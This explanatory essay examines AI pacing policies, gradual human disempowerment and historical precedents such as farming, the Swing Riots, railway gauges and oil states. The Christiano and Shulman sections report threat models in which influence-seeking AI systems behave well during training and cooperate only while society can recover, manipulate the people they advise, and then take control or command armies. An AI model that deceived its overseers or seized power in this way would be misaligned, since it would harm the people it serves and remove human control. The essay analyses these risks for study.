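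The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, expects it to make very little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median delay of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. It may still be useful if the company uses the time to make its models harder to steal.

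Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that continuing this throughout an intelligence explosion would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results for superintelligence using the same group's forecasting model. During each wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

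Limiting the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable would do more, because it slows the experiments themselves. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They think this delay would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to negotiate a lasting agreement such as Plan A.

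## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence without a takeover

Slowing AI research would give people more time to stop an AI system from seizing power, but it would help less against gradual disempowerment. Several researchers think gradual disempowerment could leave people as powerless as they are late in *AI 2027*, even if no AI system ever schemed against them.

### Christiano's slow drift and sudden end

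Paul Christiano, who proposed the output-doubling test, gave an early account of gradual disempowerment in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He notes that a goal is easier to pursue if you can measure it. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try hundreds of messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether to vote for Alice, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, since it can search through far more strategies for achieving whatever people can measure.

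Institutions often rely on measurable substitutes for what people want. A police force exists to prevent crime, but its managers may judge it by the number of complaints and by how safe residents say they feel. Both figures would improve with better policing, or if the force hid its failures and discouraged complaints. A more capable AI would find more of these shortcuts. People could correct the measures for a while, but Christiano thinks the job would eventually become too complex for them, and they would give it to AI with another measurable goal.

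He doubts that people would ever agree on a moment when things had gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Investors would still own their companies, but advisers would manipulate them into thinking they were having an effect on the world. They would have formal authority without effective control, like the minister who signs every draft unread.

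This drift could then end abruptly. Training might produce some AI systems that seek influence, because such systems would have a good reason to do well in training. Christiano says he doesn't know how common they would be. They would make themselves useful while society could still recover from their misbehaviour, but would have no reason to keep cooperating once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war or a serious cyberattack might cause the first failures, which would disrupt other systems, and people could lose control in what Christiano calls "a rapid phase transition".

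A gradual build-up of reliance on AI can end in a sudden failure, even if no AI system is trying to gain influence. Suppose a country moves ten essential services, such as electricity and payments, onto AI one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰. If all ten use the same model and one fault stops every copy, the chance is 1%. The country could take thirty years to become this dependent on one model and then lose all ten services in an afternoon. Officials who checked only how well each service was running would miss this shared risk.

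People might not get a useful warning. Christiano points out that a society that handles small failures well may never have a medium-sized one to alarm it. He also describes an ending without a visible disaster, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. They panic and try to respond, but their response depends on the same automated systems.

In the discussion under *What failure looks like*, Christiano conceded that the drift "could be pretty brief" to an onlooker, and suggested that a takeover by robots might follow about a year later. His account therefore offers little support for the view that a gradual loss of control must take decades. He also said that his median expectation was that people would solve enough of the alignment problem to avoid catastrophe, so the account describes how a failure might unfold and does not predict one.

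### Six claims about human influence

Jan Kulveit, who helped develop the idea of mixed periods, has since argued with five co-authors that the loss of influence could be permanent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these institutions can't run without human work and thought.
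3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Each institution influences the others, so a loss of human influence in one can cause losses elsewhere.
6. If the drift goes far enough across many institutions, people will be unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

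Implicit control is the less familiar idea, and most of the argument depends on it. People don't have to exercise it on purpose, and they rarely notice it because no society has ever been without it. A benefits agency that employs thousands of clerks, for example, can't easily carry out a monstrous order, because some will refuse and others will tell a journalist. An agency that runs on software has no clerks to refuse the order or report it.

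But an institution that needs people's work doesn't necessarily treat them well, as slave economies depended completely on their workers. Dependence seems to limit how badly rulers can treat people as a group, since even a brutal ruler has to keep enough of them alive and working. The rest of what people enjoy in a decent society comes from laws, habits and past political struggles, and might last for some time after their work is no longer needed.

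### The economy, culture and the state

People exercise explicit control over the economy when they spend money and implicit control when they work. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at about 70% of US output and labour's share at about 60%. Most households spend what they earn, so if companies pay for AI instead of workers, households have less to spend and companies have less reason to make what households want. Companies could still prosper by selling to governments and to one another.

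If people own the AI, the money that used to go to workers will go to these shareholders. This would preserve human influence in a sense, but in far fewer hands, and only if the shareholders could judge what their companies were doing. In Christiano's scenario, investors can't judge this.

Culture has so far had to pass through human minds. People write songs, choose which ones to repeat and teach them to their children, so a belief that ruins everyone who holds it usually struggles to spread. AI can now do much of the writing, and it may increasingly choose what people see and keep them company. Whether an idea spreads could then depend more on how well it suits the AI systems that pass it on and less on how it affects people.

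Some of this may begin in childhood. Jedlička describes a 2026 experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children became attached within days to robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort while separated from their mothers. The experiment was too short to show what happens over a whole childhood. But companies will probably design the personalities of such companions to make money, as Jedlička notes, and a child may pick up values from them that no parent or teacher chose.

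Citizens control a state explicitly through elections and implicitly because it needs them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and can't function if enough of them stop cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to give its citizens representation, and states living on oil revenue are the nearest existing comparison. Automated security forces would not refuse to fire on a crowd. The government could also use AI to influence what people believed, making it harder for them to organise, even while it continued to hold elections.

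### Getting richer and losing influence

People could lose most of their influence and still become richer, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and households spend 70 of them. If output grows tenfold while the households' share falls to 10%, they spend 100 units, 43% more than before, but their spending directs only a tenth of the economy instead of 70%.

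In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even their basic needs in a very rich economy. If households' share fell to 1%, they would spend only 10 units, a seventh of what they started with. Rising prices could have a similar effect. Data centres and automated factories need land and energy, and if their demand raised the cost of food and housing enough, households in the first example would be worse off than before despite their larger income.

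People will disagree about how bad relative disempowerment is. Almost no individual has a noticeable influence on the economy, so most people would lose influence they had only as part of a large group. In Graylin's patron phase, they would be relatively disempowered but quite comfortable. The danger is that they would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the other nine-tenths of the economy. They would have very little to bargain with if whoever was in control later wanted the land under their houses.

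### Why it would be hard to reverse

Competition would discourage anyone from being the first to resist replacing human workers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist will eventually lose their positions to people who don't, though this argument is less convincing for a tax office than for a company with many competitors.

People may also stop investing in human skills before AI is good enough to replace them. Suppose it takes ten years to train a surgeon, and students stop applying because they expect AI to do all surgery ten years from now. If they are right, the last trainees qualify just before hospitals stop needing them. If AI takes five years longer than they expected, hospitals will go five years without a new surgeon and may start using AI before it is ready. People who already have jobs can also lose their skills, which would add to the damage.

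As people become less necessary, they also lose the bargaining power to reverse the process. In an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined a society that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. He said it would then be too late to go back, because people would have no other way to get the work done and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to remove them. Most of the actors in the world would be AI systems, and they wouldn't want to reverse the change.

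The obvious remedies often shift the burden to another institution under the same pressure. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. Households then depend on the state while it comes to depend less on them. They can vote to protect the payments, but AI may have written much of what they read before voting. They could ask the state to regulate AI-written content too, but AI companies would be using their growing wealth to lobby the state and shape public opinion.

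Moving a burden can work well. Many countries moved the care of old people from families to the state in the twentieth century, and pensioners benefited because they could still vote and governments still needed their children to work. The repairs fail if every institution weakens at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because the same technology acts on all of them, as a single fault could stop all ten services in the earlier example.

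"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that aligning each AI system with its designer's intentions wouldn't be enough, because an obedient system would still help a company replace its workers or a government ignore its citizens. The paper suggests measuring human influence and strengthening it where possible, but says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Kasirzadeh's accumulating harms

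In Kulveit and colleagues' account, institutions can work very well without people. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University, describes almost the opposite danger, in which institutions become too fragile to survive. In what she calls accumulative risk, a series of relatively small disruptions weakens society "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". Writers on the worst risks from AI usually imagine a decisive event instead, such as a superintelligence taking over.

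Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to make more dangerous pathogens. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 have disappeared, too fast for workers to retrain. Few of the promised new jobs have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves.

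A society could probably cope with any one of these problems, but Kasirzadeh is more concerned with how they interact. For example, if citizens resist increased surveillance, the government may respond with even more, which weakens democratic institutions further. One system's mistake can also become another's input, so errors grow as they spread. Beyond a certain threshold, a small disturbance is enough to change the whole system suddenly.

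Suppose a society can absorb a shock of 100 units, such as a bank failure or a cyberattack, and accumulated harms reduce that capacity by 5% a year. The worst shock each year is 40 units. After 17 years the society can still absorb about 42, so it survives. After 18 years it can absorb just under 40, and a shock no larger than the earlier ones makes it collapse. People looking for the cause would probably blame the last shock, though most of the damage happened earlier.

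Societies repair themselves, and Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but she leaves others to estimate the thresholds. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a quiet decade can be interpreted as either hidden weakening or resilience. Regular stress tests would help distinguish the two, for example by checking how long a city could run its hospitals without the usual software.

Her account has a more practical advantage. People worried about human extinction and people worried about propaganda or unemployment often treat these as separate subjects. If accumulative risk is real, a government that reduces ordinary harms also makes the worst outcome less likely, and it can begin without first settling whether superintelligence is possible.

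### Jedlička's missing opposition

Jedlička thinks Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both describe societies that slide towards disaster with hardly anyone fighting back. He calls this unlikely because people resisted earlier technologies, by breaking machines and in other ways. He points out that some opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike or tried to corrupt companies' training data, and that Hollywood's writers demanded limits on the use of AI when they went on strike in 2023. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than the textile workers of the 1810s.

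People's beliefs can shape events, as when a bank fails because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. Jedlička similarly argues that whether the public blames AI for a round of layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. He imagines politics dividing between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has pushed aside, with each group becoming more hostile as the other grows.

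He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because he expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, giving them a chance to learn from one another's mistakes. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a cautious country might fall behind its competitors. A small exporter might have a few years before this mattered, while a large country with nuclear weapons could perhaps stay poorer than its rivals for decades and still run its own affairs.

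Jedlička's charge that these writers forget about resistance is partly unfair, since all of them consider it and predict that it will fail. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it, and answer "not necessarily". Christiano expects populist movements for reform but thinks they would be badly directed. Jedlička is more convincing when he says that they spend far less time on what might make resistance succeed.

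He proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of advanced AI. People would act as if the technological singularity had begun or was inevitable, and their reaction would be strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it. This break could happen before superintelligence arrived, and might prevent it from arriving.

Jedlička notes that a government could suppress an uprising and entrench the existing order for decades. He also concedes that events could follow the gradual accounts for a long time before unrest erupted, apparently without warning. His version could therefore end suddenly after a slow build-up, much as Christiano's does, except that people would cause the sudden change.

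### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers on which AI runs. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They rejected 13 that would have supported or permitted data centres. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Six local votes earlier in the year also went against data centres.

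These results support Jedlička's complaint about missing opposition. Nine of the 40 were only advisory, but most of the others have legal force, and towns obtained them through ordinary explicit control. Opposition also extends well beyond the places that voted. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre near them and 48% strongly opposed one. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) found that opinion had worsened since January, although many people were still unsure.

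However, a social singularity requires people to react to the expectation of advanced AI, and most of these voters seem to have had more immediate concerns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) mentions the rapid expansion of AI infrastructure, but alongside electricity costs and local control.

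Tom's Hardware's *Polls reveal local utility hikes and noise drive US data center protests* also reports that people's opposition had little to do with their politics or with hostility to AI. Voters might have rejected an aluminium smelter too if it had raised everyone's bills and made noise all night. Few people can have been voting against gradual disempowerment, an idea that CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* treats as unfamiliar to most of its readers.

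The votes were also too local to redirect AI development. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can try another county, state or country. Some of the partial bans apply only to data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. A statewide ban would matter more, and Trapnell cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary one. But a ban on new construction would leave Ohio's more than 200 existing data centres running.

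So the votes show resistance without a social singularity, at least so far. They also suggest that Jedlička's definition may be too narrow. If enough voters blocked data centres over their electricity bills, they would slow AI as much as if they were worried about superintelligence. But they might be easier to satisfy, because a company can offer to pay the bills.

### When protest stops working

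The most serious reply to Jedlička is that past protesters had something their opponents needed. Striking workers could stop a factory, and a government that lost the support of its soldiers or taxpayers might fall. Kulveit and colleagues argue that as states need people less, they will have less reason to make concessions, and that AI could help them detect and suppress unrest.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and 20% from highly automated companies. A general strike puts at least 80% of that revenue at risk. If AI takes over most of the work and the proportions reverse, a general strike threatens only 20%. The government could then hold out longer against the same number of equally determined strikers.

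This reply works better against strikes than against the data-centre votes. Residents of those towns used a legal right to decide what companies may build on nearby land, rather than threatening to withdraw their labour, and AI will still need land and electricity after it stops needing workers. But a local ban works only while courts and police enforce it. A state legislature could also take the power away from towns at any time, and it holds back mainly because its members need votes. The towns would lose that protection if elections stopped mattering, which could happen long after strikes had stopped working.

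Timing therefore matters more than whether people would eventually object. Hollywood's writers went on strike while studios still needed their scripts. Jedlička could argue that people who expect to lose their bargaining power have good reason to use it early, and that this makes a social singularity possible. But people often don't act on distant threats, and relative disempowerment could make many of them richer in the meantime. The data-centre protests began when people's own bills rose. By the time gradual disempowerment affected people that directly, they might have much less power to respond.

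### Could people stay half in control?

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different objection in the discussion of Christiano's post. He thinks a society only partly under human control would be unstable. If people had fairly well-aligned AI, they would use it to align later systems better and to undo earlier damage, such as the harm done by social media that manipulates people for clicks. If they could no longer undo such damage, they would soon lose nearly all control of the future. Either way, there would be little of the long drift Christiano described.

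Shulman also complained that Christiano's wording led readers to picture a society fading into irrelevance, when the scenario put AI in charge of the world's armies. Christiano accepted that he had understated the destruction. Gradual disempowerment can continue only while no human or machine is both able and willing to take over by force, so it may more often be the first stage of a takeover than an alternative to one.

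The optimistic half of Shulman's argument assumes that people can act together. A social media company with excellent, well-aligned AI might learn how its product harms users and still not change it, because changing it would lose users to a rival. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about situations like this, where everyone's AI does what its owner wants but the combined result suits hardly anyone. Better advice wouldn't solve the problem unless it also helped the companies reach an agreement and check that the others were keeping to it. Shulman is more likely to be right if AI becomes good at helping people coordinate before they lose the power to enforce their agreements.

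He did allow for one mixed outcome that could last. AI systems with robot armies take over the United States and China, while Japan keeps control of its own, and both kinds of state survive because each is strong enough to defend itself against the other. Jedlička's differences between countries would then be permanent, and whether people still governed themselves would depend on where they lived.

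## Historical precedents: farming, industrialisation, railway gauges and oil states

No society has handed its decisions to machines, so writers on AI look for evidence in earlier changes. Altman takes reassurance from the new jobs that followed the industrial revolution. Jedlička points to the riots that came with it, and to how railways settled on one track width and kept it. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits with one funded by oil. The oldest precedent is farming, and Harari's history of it closely resembles his later account of algorithms. In both, people make many small, sensible choices and end up in a position they can't leave.

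### The farming trap

In *Sapiens*, Yuval Noah Harari calls the Agricultural Revolution "history's biggest fraud" and argues that the average farmer worked harder than the average forager and ate worse. Yet each step towards farming made sense to the people who took it. A little more work brought more food, and settled families could have more children. Those children needed feeding, so their parents had to work harder still.

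In a passage that the blogger Neil Kakkar reproduces, Harari gives two reasons why early farmers didn't return to foraging. The change took so many generations that people forgot they had ever lived differently. Population growth also left too many people to feed by foraging. If ploughing let a village grow from 100 people to 110, ten of them would have had to agree to starve so that the others could go back.

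*Spread of the cycles* (Lenton and Scheffer, 2024) describes more exactly when a farming population can no longer go back to foraging. While people are few, each person gets more from foraging than from farming. As their numbers rise, each extra forager finds less, whereas an extra farmer with spare land produces about as much as the last one. At some density people start to farm a little, and they can stop again if their numbers fall. But farming supports more people than foraging does, and once a population exceeds the number that could live by foraging on the surrounding land, it can't return to foraging without losing people.

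Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers, and a farming community of 80 grows by 0.1% a year. It will pass 100 after about 223 years. Until then everyone could go back to foraging, but afterwards a return would force somebody to leave or starve. In the thirty years around the crossing, the community would grow only from 99 people to 102, so nobody living there would have reason to think that something important had happened.

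The archaeological record shows a slower and messier shift to farming than Harari's story does. He dates the domestication of the main crops to between 9500 and 3500 BC, in a passage quoted in Logos Con Carne's *Sapiens* (2023). According to *Human-Plant Coevolution*, people may have cultivated wild plants for thousands of years before domesticated forms emerged, and the new traits could take thousands more to become fixed. *When half is more than the whole* recounts, however, that experiments on einkorn, an early wheat, led the researchers Hillman and Davies to conclude that people could have domesticated it within 20 to 200 years.

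One explanation for the delay is that people tried out farming for very long periods and decided "not to go the full way with it", as the archaeologist David Wengrow says in Next Big Idea Club's *The History of Humankind Just Got a Major Rewrite*. Wengrow and the anthropologist David Graeber, who wrote *The Dawn of Everything* together, call this "play farming". According to Middle East Eye's *David Graeber vs Yuval Harari*, Harari's account, in contrast to theirs, makes the change look largely inevitable, when the evidence suggests that it depended on circumstances and that people often reversed it.

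Britain may be an example. Stevens and Fuller (2012), in *Did Neolithic farming fail?*, argue that cereal growing arrived there in about 4000 BC but that Britons largely gave it up between 3300 and 1500 BC and lived mainly from their herds. Bishop, in *Did Late Neolithic farming fail or flourish?*, tested this claim against plant remains from Scotland and thought Stevens and Fuller had missed people who kept farming there. Stevens and Fuller reply in *Alternative strategies to agriculture* that nobody has yet proved widespread cultivation in the period. They attribute the loss of cereals and a simultaneous population collapse to lower temperatures and a change in rainfall.

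If Stevens and Fuller are right, Britain went without much cereal farming for some 1,800 years. This is less of a problem for Harari than it seems. The population had fallen, which is when Lenton and Scheffer would expect people to be able to give up farming, and the Britons still kept domesticated animals. The blog Do the Math compares early farming to lighting a fire in a fireplace. The first flames may go out several times, but once the logs catch, the fire is hard to stop. This seems to fit the evidence. Wengrow and Graeber have a good case that people did not stumble into farming blindly, but they have shown much less about how a crowded farming society could have given it up.

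AI would create the same kind of trap only if there were some equivalent of the ten extra villagers. A health service might use AI to treat twice as many patients as its staff could manage alone. Anyone who withdrew the AI would then have to decide which patients to turn away. If the AI only did the same work more cheaply, withdrawing it would cost money, but nobody would go untreated.

The comparison also fails on speed. Farming began independently in at least six to ten places and spread over thousands of years, so a failure in one valley did not affect the rest of the world. One company, by contrast, can update an AI model everywhere overnight. People also still made every decision after farming began, even though it eventually gave some of them great power over others.

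### Jobs and wages in industrial Britain

Altman expects people to find "new things to do and new things to want", as they did after the industrial revolution. He adds that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. Over the long run, he is right about Britain, where far more people had paid work in 1900 than in 1800, and at much higher wages.

Higher wages took a long time to arrive. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker grew by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages grew by only 12%. Wages thus rose by about 0.2% a year on average, too little for most people to notice. Between 1840 and 1900 real wages grew faster than output per worker, by 123% compared with 90%, but somebody who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 when that period began.

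Machines were only part of the reason for the pause. Britain was also at war with France for much of the period, and its population was growing fast. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, has estimated a larger rise in wages than the series Allen used shows. Even so, average wages don't show what happened to people whose trade disappeared. By the usual estimates, Britain had about 240,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1820 and about 43,000 in 1850. Many of their grandchildren had better jobs, which fits Altman's argument, but the weavers themselves benefited little.

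Altman's timetable makes the precedent even less reassuring. He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear while technology advances faster and faster. If wages again took sixty years to catch up, the pause would last well beyond the few decades he expects a new social contract to take. He could reasonably reply that governments are now much richer and have welfare systems, but whether these help workers depends on what governments choose to do, not on any natural tendency of labour markets.

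### Luddites and threshing machines

Jedlička's first example of resistance is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. In Yorkshire and Lancashire they attacked equipment that threatened to replace them. In Nottinghamshire, where the movement started, they mostly broke knitting frames of a kind in use for generations, because employers were using them to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. Their quarrel was over who decided how to use the machines. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected districts, and the authorities in York hanged 17 men in January 1813.

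The Swing Riots were larger, and better data on them survives. They were named after "Captain Swing", the fictitious signatory of the rioters' threatening letters. Jedlička dates them from 1830 to 1834, though most of the violence came in the first year. Farm labourers had long relied on threshing, which separates grain from its husks, for up to half of their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, but it was expensive and unreliable at first and spread quickly only after 1810. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

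Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, searched newspapers and farming surveys for evidence of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes without a recorded machine and 26.1% of those with one. This difference could be misleading, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so they used soil type as a natural experiment. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers grew less on heavy clay, and parishes with heavy soil had been no more or less violent than others before 1830. Parishes with lighter soil got more machines and had more riots.

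By this method, each additional machine led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots. That can't be true of every machine, because the records contain about 600 machines and 3,000 riots, and 600 machines with that effect would have caused more than 3,800. This is probably because most machines were never recorded. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one. If each recorded machine represents about nine actual machines, each machine caused less than one riot on average, which is still a large effect.

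The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers could find other work. In parishes near a manufacturing town, it was only a third as strong as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed common land, so that labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep on it. Caprettini and Voth treat these comparisons as suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method to them. Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important it is to have a welfare system that compensates the losers.

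### What followed the riots

The army put the rioters down. A special commission passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out only 19 but transported hundreds of other people to Australia. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of such protests were often short-lived. In *Captain Swing* (1969), however, the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé thought these labourers had been the most effective machine-breakers of the century, because threshing machines did not return on the same scale. An earlier version of Caprettini and Voth's study, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that the adoption and patenting of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The published article does not include this among its conclusions, so the finding deserves some caution.

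The riots may also have helped to change the constitution. In March 1831 a bill to reform Parliament passed its main vote in the House of Commons by 302 to 301, and the government called an election to get a bigger majority. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within ten kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Voters with more riots nearby were more likely to switch to candidates who favoured reform. The riots account for about half of the reformers' gains since the 1830 election by the most cautious estimate, and for all of them by others. Rioting was not correlated with the results of the 1830 election, which took place before most of the riots, so the affected areas had probably not favoured reform all along.

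The Great Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The farm labourers who had rioted were not among the new voters, and two years later the reformed Parliament passed a much harsher poor law. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2021), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, doubt that the Act was mainly a concession to the threat of revolution. They see it as part of an effort to limit the power of the Crown. In their account, Parliament then felt safe enough to pay for professional police, so the reform led to more repression.

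Jedlička's general point holds either way, because people did resist and their resistance had unplanned political effects. But the labourers frightened voters who had property to lose and relied on human soldiers to protect it. They also rioted over only one kind of work. Threshing machines raised unemployment in winter but had no measurable effect in summer, when farmers still needed people in the fields. Factories a day or two's walk away were also hiring. If AI could do both the threshing and the factory work, displaced workers would have nowhere similar to go for jobs.

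### How railways became stuck with a gauge

Jedlička's example of lock-in is the railway gauge, the distance between the rails. George Stephenson, who built many of Britain's first railways, used 4 feet 8½ inches because the colliery wagonways he knew used roughly that width. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose a little over 7 feet for the Great Western Railway. Where the two gauges met, porters had to move all luggage and freight between trains. Engines on Brunel's gauge were faster in trials for a royal commission in 1845, but by then Britain had about 1,900 miles of Stephenson's gauge and about 270 of Brunel's.

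Railways can stay with a worse gauge even when all of them would gain by switching together. Suppose ten connected railways all use the narrow gauge, which is worth 8 points a year to each of them on its technical merits, while the broad gauge is worth 10. A railway also gains one point for every other line that shares its gauge, since trains can then run between them. Each narrow-gauge railway therefore gets 8 + 9 = 17 points. If all ten convert, each gets 10 + 9 = 19, but a railway that converts alone gets only 10, so none has an incentive to go first.

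The same arithmetic shows how the lock-in can break. If four railways convert, a fifth would get 8 + 5 = 13 points by staying and 10 + 4 = 14 by following them. Each later conversion makes the next more attractive, until all ten have changed. The first four are worse off until enough others follow, so they need an agreement, a subsidy or a government order. The cost of moving the rails would make the change harder, but the same reasoning would apply.

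The Gauge Act of 1846 required new passenger lines in Great Britain to use Stephenson's gauge, with exceptions, although the broad gauge was technically faster. Jedlička writes that this settled the "gauge war", and the Act did decide which gauge would win, but the change took decades. The Great Western went on building broad-gauge lines under the exceptions and laid a third rail on some routes so that both kinds of train could use them. The company converted its last broad-gauge track over a weekend in May 1892, 46 years after the Act.

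Jedlička names the American Civil War as the political event that replaced more than twenty incompatible gauges in the United States with one. This change also took longer than his summary suggests. Most southern railways kept their 5-foot gauge for 21 years after the Confederacy surrendered. A few large lines that connected with the North converted in the early 1880s, which made the old gauge less useful to the lines that still used it.

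### Two days in 1886

The other southern railways then changed gauge together. Their managers met in Atlanta in February 1886 and agreed on a date and a new gauge of 4 feet 9 inches, close enough to the northern standard for trains to run on both. Over the next few months, workers altered locomotives and wagons, pulled out many of the old spikes and hammered new ones three inches further in. On 31 May and 1 June, tens of thousands of men removed the remaining spikes, pushed one rail across and fastened it down. The economist Daniel Gross, in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (2020), puts the length of track converted at 13,000 miles.

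The South kept the 5-foot gauge for about fifty years because no railway wanted to convert before its neighbours. The railways gave it up when they could all agree to convert, which their existing price-fixing cartel could arrange. The difficulty of reversing the standard therefore depended more on coordination than on its age or the size of the investment in physical infrastructure. Gross found that freight moved from steamships to the railways after the conversion but prices did not fall, which suggests that the cartel kept the benefits for its members.

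Governments that feared falling behind if they restricted AI alone might similarly break an AI lock-in by agreeing to restrict AI on the same day. But the southern railways all expected to gain traffic, because they were joining a larger network. Governments that restricted AI would be leaving such a network, and a country that broke the agreement might gain an advantage over those that kept it.

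The railways also kept running trains after they changed gauge. The closest equivalent for a government would be to change its AI supplier or give the same system a different objective. Returning to human management would be more like abandoning the railways for canals, which would have taken far longer than the two-day gauge change.

Jedlička expects early choices about AI to leave what he calls "foundational imprints" on later systems. These choices include what data developers train on and whether they publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Some would be easier to change than a railway gauge, since a company can train its next model differently. Publishing the weights is much harder to undo than a choice of gauge, because nobody can recall every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

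### Do oil states answer less to their citizens?

A rentier state gets most of its income from abroad, usually by selling oil, and collects little tax from its own people. The economist Hossein Mahdavy described the idea in 1970, with Iran as his main case. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people in such states take less part in politics because they pay little tax, while the government can spend its wealth keeping the elite and the army loyal. They contrast these states with South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments needed educated workers and invested in schools and the rule of law. In their view, this helped both countries become democracies after two generations.

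Political scientists have tested the claim about oil many times. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, even after allowing for income, religion and earlier type of government. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. But the direction of causation is uncertain. If a bad government ruins a country's other industries, oil will make up a larger share of what is left, and it will seem that oil made the country undemocratic.

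Discoveries are a better test, because governments have less control over when somebody finds oil. Kevin Tsui, in *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), estimated that a discovery of 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points below its expected level of democracy after thirty years. Very few countries have that much oil. If the effect is proportional to size, a discovery of 5 billion barrels would lower the level of democracy by only about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from ordinary political changes.

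Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo reached the opposite conclusion in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Because countries such as Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in far more than oil, Haber and Menaldo compared each country with its own past rather than with other countries, using data on 168 countries going back as far as 1800. When a country came to rely more on oil and minerals, it did not become more authoritarian in the long run, and if anything it became slightly more democratic.

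Jørgen Andersen and Ross offered a way to reconcile these results in *The Big Oil Change* (2014). Before the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or demanded far better terms, while oil prices rose steeply. When Andersen and Ross re-examined Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil made a transition to democracy less likely only after this change. This makes sense, since oil can't free a government from relying on taxes if foreign companies keep the profit.

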